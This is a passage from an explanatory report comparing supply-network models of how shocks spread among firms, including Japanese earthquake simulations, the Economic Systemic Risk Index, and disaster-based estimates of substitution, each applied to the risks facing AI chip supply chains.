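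*Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* (Inoue and Todo, 2019) applied equal damage to the real network and to random networks with about as many firms and links. The random networks lost much less. They have no hubs, so a shortage passes through more firms as it spreads, and at each step the rationing rule lets consumers absorb part of it. A modeller who used random links to fill gaps in data on the AI supply chain would therefore probably underestimate the damage, at least with this rationing rule.

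Inoue and Todo also used the fitted model to forecast losses from a magnitude-nine earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's industrial Pacific coast. Geologists put the probability of such an earthquake within 30 years at more than 70%. The model predicts a direct loss of 0.47% of GDP and an indirect loss of 10.6%. The forecast uses the same stocks, idle days and recovery rate as the 2011 simulation, although the new earthquake would hit a different region with many more factories. The forecast can't be tested yet because the earthquake hasn't happened.

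### The Economic Systemic Risk Index

Diem and colleagues study a narrower case, in which one firm stops operating and every other firm starts undamaged. Their model does not include inventories or recovery.

The calculation divides each firm's inputs into two groups. An essential input limits production in the Leontief way, while losing a non-essential input reduces output only in proportion to its share of the firm's purchases. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026), a paper on software for computing the index, gives a carpenter's nails as an example of an essential input and food for a factory canteen as an example of a non-essential one. The software also has a third group for inputs, such as consulting, whose loss has no short-run effect. In the Hungarian study, Diem and colleagues treated goods from physical producers as essential to other physical producers and services as non-essential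 to everyone. They gave traders and service firms no essential inputs.

The rule that suppliers with small market shares are easier to replace takes the form of a replaceability factor for each supplier *j*,

*σ*ⱼ = min(1, *j*'s normal sales ÷ remaining output of *j*'s industry).

A factor of 1 means customers can replace nothing, and a factor near zero means they can replace almost everything. If a firm with a tenth of the market stops producing, its factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. A firm with half of the market has a factor of 1, because its competitors would have to double their output at once to replace it. The factor rises if competitors also run into shortages.

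The share of an input that customer *i* can still get is then

1 − Σ *σ*ⱼ × *Λ*ⱼᵢ × (1 − *h*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over its suppliers of that input, and *h*ⱼ is the share of normal output that supplier *j* still produces. For an essential input, *Λ*ⱼᵢ is *j*'s share of what *i* buys of that input. The calculation pools all non-essential inputs, and for those *Λ*ⱼᵢ is *j*'s share of everything *i* buys. The customer's output falls to the smallest of the resulting shares. Separately, each supplier loses orders in proportion to the sales it made to customers that have cut back.

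These steps repeat until no firm's output changes by more than one percentage point. Each firm's final output is the lower of its downstream result, which reflects missing inputs, and its upstream result, which reflects missing orders. The index then weights each firm's loss by its sales:

ESRI = Σ (firm's sales ÷ all firms' sales) × (1 − *h*).

### A cascade by hand

In the earlier example, now with some new numbers, glassmaker A sells €20 million of glass a year, all to lamp maker C, and glassmaker B sells €60 million, all to car maker D. C, the only lamp maker, sells €60 million of lamps to D and to a shop. Lamps make up a quarter of the shop's purchases. A sand pit sells €40 million of sand, a quarter of it to A and the rest to B. For simplicity, the index here counts all sales, whereas the Hungarian version counts only sales to other firms in the data.

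Suppose A stops producing. It had a quarter of the glass market, and B's €60 million remains, so A's replaceability factor is 20 ÷ 60, or one third. Glass is essential to C and A was its only glass supplier, so C loses ⅓ × 1 × 1, or a third of its output. Upstream, the sand pit loses the quarter of its sales that went to A.

In the second round, C's shortage reaches its customers. C was the only firm in the lamp industry, so its factor is 1. Lamps are essential to D, which loses a third of its output. The shop can sell other things, so it loses only 1 × ¼ × ⅓, or one twelfth. Nothing changes in the third round, so the calculation ends.

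| Firm | Normal sales (€ million) | Share lost | Loss (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassmaker A | 20 | all | 20 |
| Glassmaker B | 60 | none | 0 |
| Sand pit | 40 | 1/4 | 10 |
| Lamp maker C | 60 | 1/3 | 20 |
| Car maker D | 300 | 1/3 | 100 |
| Shop | 120 | 1/12 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | | 160 |

A's index is 160 ÷ 600, or about 27%. If C could not have replaced any glass, C and D would have stopped completely, the shop would have lost a quarter of its sales, and the index would have been 70%.

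In the equations, C replaces two thirds of its missing glass, about €13 million worth, but B, the only other glassmaker, neither produces more nor delivers less to D. This amounts to assuming that competitors have enough spare capacity, which is reasonable for a firm with 2% of the brick market but would be badly wrong for memory makers that have already sold everything they can produce.

The factor also depends on how broadly statisticians define an industry. If the glass industry also included bottle makers with sales of €320 million, A's share would drop to 5% and C's predicted loss would fall from 33% to about 5%, even though no bottle maker can produce lamp glass. A maker of AI processors that shares an industry code with makers of simpler electronic components would look replaceable for the same reason. A narrow category can cause the opposite error, because a firm with half of the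 market counts as irreplaceable even if its customers have already tested a competitor's product.

Treating missing inputs and missing orders separately leaves out another loss. If C also bought wire, its wire supplier would lose nothing in this calculation, although C would need a third less wire. Similarly, in the AI chip chain, a stoppage in packaging wouldn't reduce the memory makers' sales in the model, even though the packaging plant and the memory makers serve the same chip designers. Diem and colleagues acknowledge the omission of this type of loss.

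### Thirty-two Hungarian firms

Diem and colleagues calculated the index for 91,595 Hungarian firms from value-added tax records for 2017. They counted a supply link only if the two firms had traded at least twice, with at least 90 days between the first and last transaction. This left 54% of the links but 93% of the trade by value. The records don't list products, so they used each firm's industry code, one of about 600, to represent everything it sells.

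The failure of any one of 32 firms would cut output by about 23%. Only 165 firms would each cause a loss of more than 1%, and the median firm would cause a loss of about 0.0002%. The 32 firms are in industries such as energy, chemicals, electronics and vehicles, but privacy rules prevent Diem and colleagues from naming them.

The 32 firms have nearly equal index values because the failure of any one of them sets off the same cascade. About two thirds of them depend on one another for critical inputs, so if one stops, the others stop too. The remaining third supply that group. Some of these suppliers are small and would have a low index if their customers were less critical. Sales predict the index quite well for most Hungarian firms, but not for these 32, whose sales differ by a factor of up to about 10,000.

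This group depends heavily on which inputs are assumed to be essential. Diem and colleagues found 66 firms with an index of about 42% when they made every input essential, but no such group when they made every input non-essential. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) applies the same index to another reconstruction of a national network and again finds a core of around 50 firms, most with values near 21%. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on tax records, but both studies use the same rules for how losses spread, so their agreement isn't evidence that a real failure would do this much damage.

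The group also changes quickly. Of the 32 firms at the top in 2016, only 20 were still there a year later. A firm can enter or leave the group by gaining or losing a single critical customer, and about 55% of supply links disappear within a year, according to *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2025).

Inoue and Todo ran a similar experiment for Japan. They simulated destroying each of 7,332 randomly chosen firms, one at a time, and measured the output lost over a year. The loss was below 0.001% of national output in 86.6% of cases and above 10% in 9.7%. In Hungary, fewer than 0.1% of firms had an index of even 5%. Both studies found that most firms have little effect and a few have a very large one, but the share of firms with very large effects is more than a hundred times higher in Japan. The countries differ, but the models'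 rules probably explain much of the gap. In the Japanese experiment, the destroyed firm never recovers and its customers can turn only to suppliers they already have. In the Hungarian calculation, customers of a small supplier can replace most of what they lost. The two models could therefore give very different forecasts for the same chip plant, even if a forecaster made the same assumptions about chips in both.

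Diem and colleagues recommend using the index to rank firms by importance rather than as "a precise estimate of the actually lost total output". The rounds of the calculation have no fixed duration, so the index can't show whether a loss would arrive in a week or a year. The tax records also omit imports and exports. Diem and colleagues scale down each link to allow for purchases outside the data, which in effect assumes that imported inputs keep arriving.

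Devetak and Klimek also let users weight firms in the index by quantities other than output in money, such as their number of workers. If firms were weighted by the computing capacity of the AI chips they ship, the index would give the share of new AI compute lost when a given supplier stops operating. The calculation would still need a realistic replaceability factor for each supplier and a separate estimate of how long the loss would last.

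### Why the ratio of indirect to direct loss varies

These models put the indirect loss from the 2011 earthquake at about 100 times the direct loss, but the ratio in Inoue and Todo's simulations ranges from below 1 to over 100. Multiplying a damaged chip plant's output by 100 is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the indirect loss.

| Simulated shock | Direct loss (% of annual GDP) | Indirect loss (% of annual GDP) | Ratio |
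|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 earthquake | 0.02 | 2.3 | about 100 |
| Nankai earthquake | 0.47 | 10.6 | about 20 |
| Tokyo lockdown, 1 day | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Tokyo lockdown, 1 month | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Tokyo lockdown, 2 months | 3.5 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

The lockdown figures come from Inoue and Todo's simulation of closing all non-essential businesses in central Tokyo during the COVID-19 pandemic. It used the same nine days of stock as the earthquake study.

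The ratio falls as the initial shock grows because cascades overlap. A factory that has already stopped for lack of steel loses nothing more when its glass supplier fails. The Nankai earthquake would destroy 12 times as much daily production as the 2011 earthquake did, but the total loss over a year would be only 4.5 times as large. A larger initial shock also leaves less production to lose indirectly. The businesses closed in the Tokyo lockdown account for 21% of Japan's production, so even if every other firm stopped, the indirect loss on any day could be at most 3.7 times the direct loss.

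The ratio of total to direct losses grows the longer a disruption lasts, since inventories protect customers at first. In Inoue and Todo's 2019 simulations, 10,000 random firms permanently lost half of their capacity, a direct loss of about 0.5% of national output. Total output was down 8% after 30 days and 48% after 200 days, so the ratio rose from about 15 to 95 without any further direct damage. When the same capacity loss came from 5,000 firms closing completely, output eventually fell by 80%. These simulations included no recovery, and Inoue and Todo note that they hadn't validated the inventory levels.

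The ratio of indirect to direct loss also depends on what counts as direct. Devetak and Klimek describe the 2011 indirect loss, about 11 trillion yen, as more than 100 times the "direct physical losses". But the direct figure, 0.02% of GDP or about 100 billion yen, is the production that damaged firms lost while they recovered. The estimated damage to buildings, infrastructure and other property was 16.9 trillion yen, which makes the indirect loss about 0.65 times the property damage.

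For AI chips, a ratio measured in money would be misleading even if a modeller could calculate it exactly. Losing all logic dies or all memory would stop production and remove the same amount of computing power. But on Epoch AI's cost shares of 13% for logic dies and 63% for memory, each dollar of missing dies would hold up about $6.70 of other components, while each dollar of missing memory would hold up only about 60 cents, making the ratio more than ten times higher for dies.

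## How much the results depend on data detail and substitution rules

The Japanese and Hungarian models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which assumption matters most. Researchers have run cleaner tests that change one modelling choice and keep everything else the same. These tests vary how finely the data divide the economy, how a customer replaces a lost supplier, how many firms fail at once, or how the supply links are arranged. The rule for replacing suppliers can change the result more than tenfold, and it also explains much of the effect of product data and of several firms failing at once.

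### From industries to firms

Diem and colleagues used Hungarian tax records for 2019 to build a network of 243,399 firms and 1.1 million supply links, then added it up into a table of 86 industries. Any difference between forecasts made with the network and with the table therefore comes from grouping firms into industries. The shock imitated the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. A firm that had cut a fifth of its workers between January and May 2020 started the simulation with a fifth less output.

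The industry table predicted a loss of 9.6% of national output, and the firm network predicted 11.5%. Diem and colleagues then reshuffled the job cuts among the firms in each industry 1,000 times, keeping each industry's total the same. The table's estimate stayed at 9.6% because it doesn't distinguish between firms in the same industry, while the network's estimates ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%. The table's estimate was 18.7% lower than the network's on average and 37.1% lower in the worst case.

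Those percentages compare one model's results with another's, not with what actually happened. Hungary's GDP fell by 14.2% in the second quarter of 2020, but GDP doesn't measure the same thing as sales between firms, so it can't show which forecast was closer.

Adding up firms into one industry can hide losses, partly because it assumes that firms can share inputs. Suppose an industry consists of two equal workshops that both need steel and glass. One loses half of its steel and the other loses half of its glass, so each can make only half of its usual output. The industry as a whole has lost only a quarter of its steel and a quarter of its glass, so a calculation from industry totals shows output falling by a quarter, as if the workshops could swap their spare steel and glass.

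The table still predicts smaller losses than the firm network when inputs are easier to substitute. When Diem and colleagues let every input fully replace every other, the table predicted a loss of 5.5% and the firm network 9.5% to 10.8%. The reshuffling mattered much less in this version, but the gap between the table and the network grew. In an equilibrium model like that of Acemoglu and colleagues, the table again predicted 5.5% and the network 5.8% to 8.2%.

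The table underestimated losses most for makers of computer, electronic and optical products, by 59.5% on average, so the firm network predicted losses about two and a half times as large. These firms sell to very different mixes of industries. To compare two firms' customers, Diem and colleagues took the smaller of the two firms' sales shares for each customer industry and added these up. If one firm sells only to car makers and another sells half to car makers and half to hospitals, the overlap is 50%. Among electronics makers with more than 35 customers, the average overlap was 14%, about half the average across industries, although only 13 electronics firms had that many customers. Their inputs overlapped by about a third, which is typical of other industries. Overlaps were even lower among electronics makers with only a few suppliers or customers.

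Hungary has no plants that make advanced AI processors, so the 59.5% isn't an estimate for AI hardware. Forecasters also can't correct an industry-level forecast, such as those for a war over Taiwan, by adding a fixed percentage, because industry data can also overstate losses. The table's losses for one branch of Hungarian finance were 150% too high. Diem and colleagues point out that nobody has yet worked out under what conditions industry data understate losses.

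### From industries to products

Most firm-level models still assume that all firms in an industry make the same product. Inoue and Todo (2025), in *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products*, tested this assumption by combining their Japanese supply data with a census that lists each plant's products. The resulting network has 183,951 manufacturing plants belonging to 157,537 firms.

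Their model here is simpler than their earthquake model. One randomly chosen plant stops. In the next round, each of its customers may stop too, with a probability that depends on the share of the customer's suppliers of the same product that have stopped. Suppose a pump maker buys bolts from one plant and castings from another, and the bolt plant stops. If the data class both as metal products, the pump maker has lost one of two interchangeable suppliers. If the data list bolts and castings separately, it has lost its only supplier of bolts, and its risk of stopping is twice as high.

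Rolf and colleagues report that classifying goods by product instead of industry raised the share of inactive firms in these simulations from about 11% to 23%. Many plants make several products, which gives customers more possible replacements, but the finer categories had a larger effect. When Inoue and Todo assumed that every product could replace every other, hardly any closures spread. Splitting firms into plants also made shocks spread further, but the effect was modest compared with that of product data.

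The doubling is more informative than the percentages because Inoue and Todo set the basic probability that a closure spreads rather than estimating it from real closures. They also had to infer which plants supply one another. To decide what goes into a product, they counted possible supply links and kept only the inputs that appeared at least half as often as the most common one. If the most common input had 10,000 links, they would drop any input with fewer than 5,000. This rule works for steel or plastic, but it could discard an essential chemical that only a few plants make, and chip production depends on such inputs.

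Trade records may provide better product data. *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (2025) uses sales between firms in different countries to infer which products are inputs to others. Such data would suit the AI chip supply chain better than national tax records, because the chain's most important links cross borders.

### Loose and strict replacement rules

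In Inoue and Todo's simulations, a customer can turn only to suppliers it already has. Rolf and colleagues let customers look for new ones, and tested how much the results depend on which firms count as possible replacements. They used MarkLines, a commercial database, to build a network of about 77,000 firms in the global car industry. When a supplier fails in their model, each of its customers contacts up to three possible replacements a week, but most suppliers can expand their sales by only about a quarter. A customer that doesn't find a replacement before its stock runs out will probably drop out of the network, and then its own customers have to start searching.

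The loose rule, taken from an earlier model, lets any firm that shares at least one product with the failed supplier replace it. MarkLines lists 101 products for Robert Bosch Korea, including brakes, infotainment systems and door modules, but records Bosch selling only engine control units and on-board diagnostics to the car maker Beijing Hyundai. Under the loose rule, a firm that makes only door modules could replace Bosch as the supplier of engine control units. Because large suppliers have such long product lists, the median lost product has about 31,000 candidate replacements.

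Under the strict rule, a candidate has to make something similar to the lost product itself. Rolf and colleagues used an OpenAI language model to turn each product name into a list of numbers, and counted two products as substitutes if their numbers were close enough. The strict rule cut the median to about 830 candidates.

They then simulated the failure of suppliers with many links, changing only this rule. On average, 3.4 further firms dropped out under the loose rule and 16.1 under the strict one. In four versions of the experiment, the strict rule made the cascades 4.2 to 4.8 times larger. It barely changed how often a failure spread, which happened in 60% to 65% of runs under either rule.

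The typical car part has plenty of possible suppliers under both rules, so the difference comes from a small group of parts that are hard to replace. About 7% of lost products had ten or fewer possible suppliers under the strict rule, compared with 0.03% under the loose rule. High-bandwidth memory, which has three large makers, would belong to the hard-to-replace group.

The exact size of the effect is very uncertain, because MarkLines records the products for only 6% of supply links. Rolf and colleagues filled in the other 94% by drawing products at random from each supplier's list. To check this method, they hid the known products and guessed them in the same way. The real products had a median of 147 possible suppliers and the guessed ones had 623, so random guessing made parts look too easy to replace. The table shows the results when they changed the guesses or the degree of similarity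 they required.

| Version of the experiment | Firms lost, loose rule | Firms lost, strict rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 3.4 | 16.1 | 4.8 |
| Guesses favour scarce products, matching the known links | 2.9 | 51.8 | 17.6 |
| Guesses favour common products | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Less similarity required | 3.4 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| More similarity required | 3.4 | 42.8 | 12.7 |

The ratio of 1.2 is probably too low, because it comes from guesses that fit the known links badly. The ratio of 17.6 comes from the guesses that fit best, but 99% of the known links lead to firms with no customers of their own in the data, mostly car makers, and parts deeper in the supply chain may be easier to replace. Rolf and colleagues consider it established that strict replacement rules make cascades larger, but they report the size of the effect only as a range.

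Even the strict rule can overstate how easily buyers could switch suppliers, because product names don't show specifications, tooling or whether a customer has approved a supplier. Two companies' memory stacks could have the same name and count as perfect substitutes even if only one had passed the customer's tests.

Rolf and colleagues ranked suppliers by the links leading out from them, up to three steps downstream. This ranking identified 20 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage in the same simulations, and adding the number of possible substitutes for each product raised that to 32. The map of supply links was much better at predicting which firms a regional disaster would reach. It therefore helps a forecaster list the companies exposed to a chip plant's failure, but is much less useful for predicting which of them would have to stop.

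However, the model doesn't forecast disasters realistically. In a scenario with the geography of the 2011 earthquake, each of Japan's five main car makers dropped out in at least 94% of runs. Firms that drop out never return in this model, but the real factories recovered after a temporary shutdown.

### Two failures at once

An earthquake can damage several plants at once, and an export control can cut off every supplier in a country. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) studied whether two failures together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They used tax records on 86,385 firms in Ecuador to calculate the ESRI for individual firms and pairs of firms.

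For most pairs of firms, the sum of their separate losses is a good estimate of their joint loss. Out of two million randomly chosen pairs, 0.14% caused a joint loss more than four times the sum. Over all pairs, the average joint loss was 0.71% higher than the average sum. A joint loss can also be smaller than the sum, because cascades overlap. In the most extreme case, two firms whose separate losses added up to 0.36% of the network's output together caused a loss of 94%, or 257 times as much.

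The cause is the index's replaceability factor, which divides a supplier's normal sales by its industry's remaining output. Suppose a refinery buys all its valves from a small firm with 4% of the valve market. A large firm has 92%, and a third firm has the other 4%. If the small firm fails alone, the factor is 4 ÷ 96, and the refinery loses about 4% of its output. If the large firm fails alone, the refinery loses nothing, because it buys no valves from that firm. If both fail, the factor is 4 ÷ 4, or 1, and the refinery stops completely, even if the two failed firms share no customers.

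The pair with the 257-fold loss follows this pattern. The small supplier serves one of 64 firms whose individual failure would cut Ecuador's output by more than 80% in the model. Without that firm, the amplification would be far smaller, so the 257-fold figure is no more credible than the claim that one company could stop most of a national economy. By comparison, the 32 most critical firms in Hungary had an index of only about 23%. Since firms in the model can't adjust over time, Fialkowski and colleagues suggest reading the losses as an upper bound if the cascades take months to unfold.

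Dangerous pairs are also hard to recognise in advance. In Ecuador's seafood industry, losing the largest cargo handler would cut the network's output by 6.5%, and losing the fifth-largest would cut it by 0.2%, but losing both would cut it by 35%. Losing the two largest would cut it by only 6.7%. The two firms can also be in different industries. In 17 of the 32 damaging pairs that Fialkowski and colleagues examined closely, failures in two different industries combined to weaken a third that both supplied, directly or indirectly.

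The 0.14% applies to random pairs, and disasters and government controls don't hit firms at random. But the amplification also requires spare capacity that a second failure can remove. Suppose three equal companies make all the memory for AI chips, and a chip designer buys a third from each. Under the index's formula, the designer loses a sixth of its output if one company stops, because the other two replace half of the missing memory. If two companies stop, it loses two thirds, which is twice the sum of the separate losses. If all three companies had already sold everything they could make, the first failure would reduce the designer's output by a third and the second by another third, with no amplification. For a component in short supply, the model's main error would be understating the loss from a single failure.

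### Different links between the same firms

Forecasters rarely know exactly who supplies whom, so it matters whether errors in those links cause errors in the predicted losses. Zelbi and colleagues rearranged the links in networks of about 1,000 firms each, taken from the data for Ecuador and Hungary. In each step, two customers in the same industry swapped suppliers, and the two suppliers also shared an industry with each other. Every firm kept the same quantity of each input and nearly the same sales.

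Random exchanges changed the average ESRI by less than 10% in all six cases. Inoue and Todo found that random networks lose much less than real ones, but their random networks had no hubs, whereas these exchanges keep large suppliers large. A forecaster who knows the suppliers' sizes but mixes up some of their customers might therefore still get the average risk about right.

Forecasting the effects of a single chip plant's failure depends on knowing that plant's own customers, and an average across firms is little help. When Zelbi and colleagues chose exchanges that reduced risk, the average index fell by 16% to 50%, and the index of many of the riskiest firms in Ecuador's soft drinks network fell by half or more. One firm's index fell almost to zero, although the firm still sold about as much as before.

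The sizes of the links can also matter. When Zelbi and colleagues used data on how much each firm bought instead of treating all links as equal, the average index almost doubled in the soft drinks network but barely changed in the seafood network. A map drawn from company websites, which shows who trades with whom but not how much, could therefore be nearly as good as a complete one or badly misleading, and a forecaster couldn't tell which from the map alone.

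### The range for a single plant

Multiplying the ratios from these experiments would exaggerate the uncertainty. The studies measure different things, such as lost sales and the number of firms that drop out, and some of the ratios reflect the same assumption about how many substitutes exist. Losses also can't exceed 100%. Applying the index's replacement formula to one hypothetical plant gives a better sense of the range.

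Suppose a plant does a fifth of all packaging for AI chips and accounts for 1% of sales in a broad electronics category. If it stops while every other plant keeps working, AI chip output falls by the share of packaging that chip designers can't replace, because every chip needs packaging.

| Who can replace the lost packaging | Loss of AI chips in total | Loss for a designer that uses only this plant |
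|---|---|---|
| Any electronics maker | 0.2% | 1% |
| Any other packaging plant | 5% | 25% |
| Nobody in time | 20% | 100% |

In the middle row, for example, the plant has a fifth of the market, which equals a quarter of the other packaging plants' combined output. The replaceability factor is therefore 0.25, and a designer that relies on the plant loses a quarter of its chips.

The highest forecast is 100 times the lowest, although all three rows use the same plant, supply links and formula. More complete maps of the network would do little to narrow this range. A forecaster would need to know whether other plants can package the same designs, and how much spare capacity they have before the designers' stocks run out.

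## What earthquakes and other disasters show about the models

After a disaster, economists can measure how much a supplier's customers lost instead of assuming how easily they could replace that supplier. Earthquakes and storms are useful for this because they damage some suppliers and spare others for reasons unrelated to their customers' business. Studies of these events consistently show that losses spread along supply links and that firms struggle for months to replace specialised inputs. They provide much less evidence on whether anyone could have forecast which firms would lose, or how much.

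### Losses outside the disaster area

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the 2011 earthquake in Japan using supply-link data from the same source as Inoue and Todo's simulations. They had sales figures for 750,237 firms, of which 20,861 had their headquarters in the 41 worst-affected municipalities. They sorted the other firms by how many supply links separated them from that area. They left out all remaining firms in the four surrounding prefectures to avoid counting physical damage as supply-chain damage. The comparison group was firms at least five links away.

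The table shows how far sales growth fell behind the comparison group in the year after the earthquake.

| Links from the disaster area | Downstream firms (percentage points) | Upstream firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effects disappeared. They also accounted for the power shortages that Inoue and Todo had left out of their model. The shortages barely affected western Japan because its grid runs at a different frequency from the east's. Direct customers there still lost 4.3 percentage points of growth, so the shock did travel through supply links.

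The exact size of the effect is less certain. The data give only the location of each firm's headquarters, so some customers may have had damaged plants of their own. Among firms with a single plant, direct customers lost 2.3 points instead of 3.8. The sample also includes only firms with sales figures for all three years, so it probably misses firms that the earthquake put out of business.

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) found a similar pattern in the United States. It covered 41 disasters between 1980 and 2013 that each caused over $1 billion of damage, from the eruption of Mount St. Helens to floods in Colorado. American accounting rules require listed firms to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers to 2,051 customers. They excluded pairs within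 300 miles of each other.

When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. A disaster at a firm that supplied the customer only in other years had no such effect. The suppliers' own growth fell in the first three quarters after the disaster, while their customers' losses were largest in the third and fourth quarters. The customers' sales did not rebound afterwards, so they were lost rather than postponed.

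These losses are large for such small inputs. The suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, and a disaster reduced the suppliers' sales growth by roughly 4 points. If a customer's loss had been proportional to the input's share of its costs, it would have been about 4% × 2.5%, or 0.1%. If the customer needed a fixed amount of the input for each unit of output and could not replace any of it, the loss would have been about 4%. The measured loss of 2 to 3 points is much closer to 4%. The comparison is rough because 2.5% is probably an underestimate and the data don't show how far deliveries to each customer fell.

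Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that each dollar of sales lost by suppliers led to $2.40 of lost sales at their customers. In Inoue and Todo's simulation of the 2011 earthquake, the indirect loss was about 100 times the direct loss. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Barrot and Sauvagnat's covers only listed American firms and counts losses only at the suppliers' direct customers. Still, their estimate doesn't support a multiple anywhere near 100.

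### Inputs that customers could not replace

The American loss is an average, and losses varied greatly by type of supplier. Barrot and Sauvagnat sorted suppliers in three ways, each meant to separate makers of specialised inputs from the rest.

| Definition of a specialised supplier | Customer's loss, specialised supplier (percentage points) | Customer's loss, other supplier (percentage points) |
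|---|---|---|
| Makes differentiated goods, not standard ones with a market price | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Holds many recent patents | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Specialised suppliers cause nearly all of the damage under the first definition, but only about twice as much as other suppliers under the other two. Makers of advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory would almost certainly count as specialised under all three.

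The same study also provides a weak test of the replacement rule in the Economic Systemic Risk Index, which makes a supplier harder to replace when its competitors have lost output too. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customers did not lose more when a disaster had affected over 10%, 30% or 50% of the supplier's industry. The test is weak because the median disaster affected only 8% of the supplier's industry, but it suggests that a forecaster can learn more from how specialised an input is than from its maker's market share.

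When a disaster struck a specialised supplier, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales, even though the disaster had not hit them. The index leaves out this type of loss.

In a VoxEU column, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggested that their results probably extend to other shocks at single firms, such as strikes, and to stoppages at one division of a company. A fire at a chip plant is a shock of this kind. An export control is different because it can cut off many suppliers at once and may last for years.

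The lowest estimates of substitution come from American factories with Japanese owners. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used customs records to follow these factories month by month after the 2011 earthquake. Inputs from Japan made up about 22% of their costs, compared with 1% at other firms. Relative to similar multinationals, their component imports had fallen by about half by June, and their output by about half by May. Both recovered by the autumn.

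Boehm and colleagues had no monthly output figures for most of these companies, so they used the companies' exports to Canada and Mexico instead. For cars, they could compare this measure with actual production. Output at Japanese-owned car plants in North America was almost 60% below normal in May, close to the 53% fall in exports for all the Japanese-owned companies.

Suppose a factory's costs are half Japanese parts and half American labour and materials, and half of the Japanese parts fail to arrive. If the factory could easily substitute American inputs for Japanese ones, output would fall by about a quarter. If it had to use them in fixed proportions, output would fall by half, as much as the imports. This comparison works only if the factory keeps its American workers and materials, because cutting those by half as well would halve output however easy substitution was. Boehm and colleagues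 found that the companies had not reduced their workforces much, so they took the matching falls in imports and output as evidence of nearly fixed proportions.

They then estimated elasticities of substitution for 105 of these companies. The elasticity was 0.20 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the company's labour and equipment. For other multinationals that imported from Japan, the elasticity between materials was 0.62. One likely reason is that the Japanese-owned companies bought 86% of their imported components from within their own corporate groups, and many of those parts were probably made for them alone. AI chip designers also depend on parts made to their own designs, although they buy them from other companies.

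Output fell at the same time as imports, which suggests that these companies had only small stocks of parts. That fits the nine days of stock in the Japanese simulation. But a third of the companies were in the motor industry, and chip designers may hold much larger stocks.

### Why substitution looks easier over a year

Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.18 between inputs for the year after the same earthquake. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above one, meaning buyers shift spending away from an input that becomes more expensive, and complements when it is below one, meaning they spend more on that input. The Japanese inputs therefore look like strong complements over a few months and weak substitutes over a year.

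Part of the explanation is that customers find alternatives during the year, as Elliott and Jackson's theory predicts. Substitution appears much easier over even longer periods. Carvalho and colleagues cite Peter and Ruane's estimates of elasticities of substitution of 4.7 to 8 for Indian factories over seven years, although those are for broad categories of materials.

The studies also cover different inputs. Boehm and colleagues chose companies that relied heavily on parts from their Japanese owners. The Japanese estimate of 1.18 is an average across hundreds of thousands of firms, and the model behind it treats every input as equally easy to replace. That average could include many office supplies with a high elasticity and a few vital components with an elasticity near zero.

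The third reason is that the estimates come from different evidence. Boehm and colleagues compared each company's inputs with its own output. Carvalho and colleagues used the pattern of sales across firms, in a model where prices adjust. Suppose a disruption at a supplier makes a pump maker's pumps more expensive. If the pump maker's sales then fall relative to other firms' sales, in their model this means that buyers have switched to other products, so inputs are substitutes. But sales would also fall if prices stayed fixed and the pump maker simply had too few parts. The same fall in customers' sales can therefore imply easy substitution in one model and very difficult substitution in another. Using 1.18 to forecast the first months after a chip plant stops would be a mistake.

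The table uses the earlier formula for losing half of the world's advanced packaging to show how much the choice of elasticity between inputs matters. Packaging stays at 15% of component costs, and only the elasticity changes.

| Source of the elasticity | Period | Elasticity | Predicted fall in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues, Japanese-owned companies | 6 months | 0.20 | 26% |
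| The same, 95% confidence interval | 6 months | 0.02 to 0.43 | 48% to 14% |
| Boehm and colleagues, other multinationals | 6 months | 0.62 | 12% |
| Carvalho and colleagues | 1 year | 1.18 | 9% |
| Peter and Ruane, lowest estimate | 7 years | 4.7 | 8% |

The statistical uncertainty in the first estimate matters more than the difference between a year and seven years. With only 105 companies, Boehm and colleagues could not distinguish an elasticity that would cut AI chip output by half from one that would cut it by a seventh. They also warn that an elasticity applies only to the length and type of shock it was estimated from. Their figures come from a disruption of a few months, when companies had good reason to wait for their usual supplier to recover. A chip designer that expected to lose a plant for two years would have a stronger reason to pay for a new design.

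### Two estimates for one earthquake

Carvalho and colleagues also used their model to estimate that the earthquake cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. When they removed every supply link between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the estimate fell to 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage in the model. Both estimates assume that firms in the disaster area lost 32.5% of their buildings and equipment, but government figures are consistent with anything from 22% to 43%.

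In Inoue and Todo's simulation, the same earthquake causes a loss of about 11 trillion yen, or 2.3% of GDP, nearly five times Carvalho and colleagues' estimate. The two figures measure somewhat different things. Inoue and Todo fitted their simulation to mining and manufacturing output, and it adds up lost production on the assumption that prices stay fixed and firms find no new suppliers. Carvalho and colleagues estimated the change in annual GDP after prices and purchases had adjusted.

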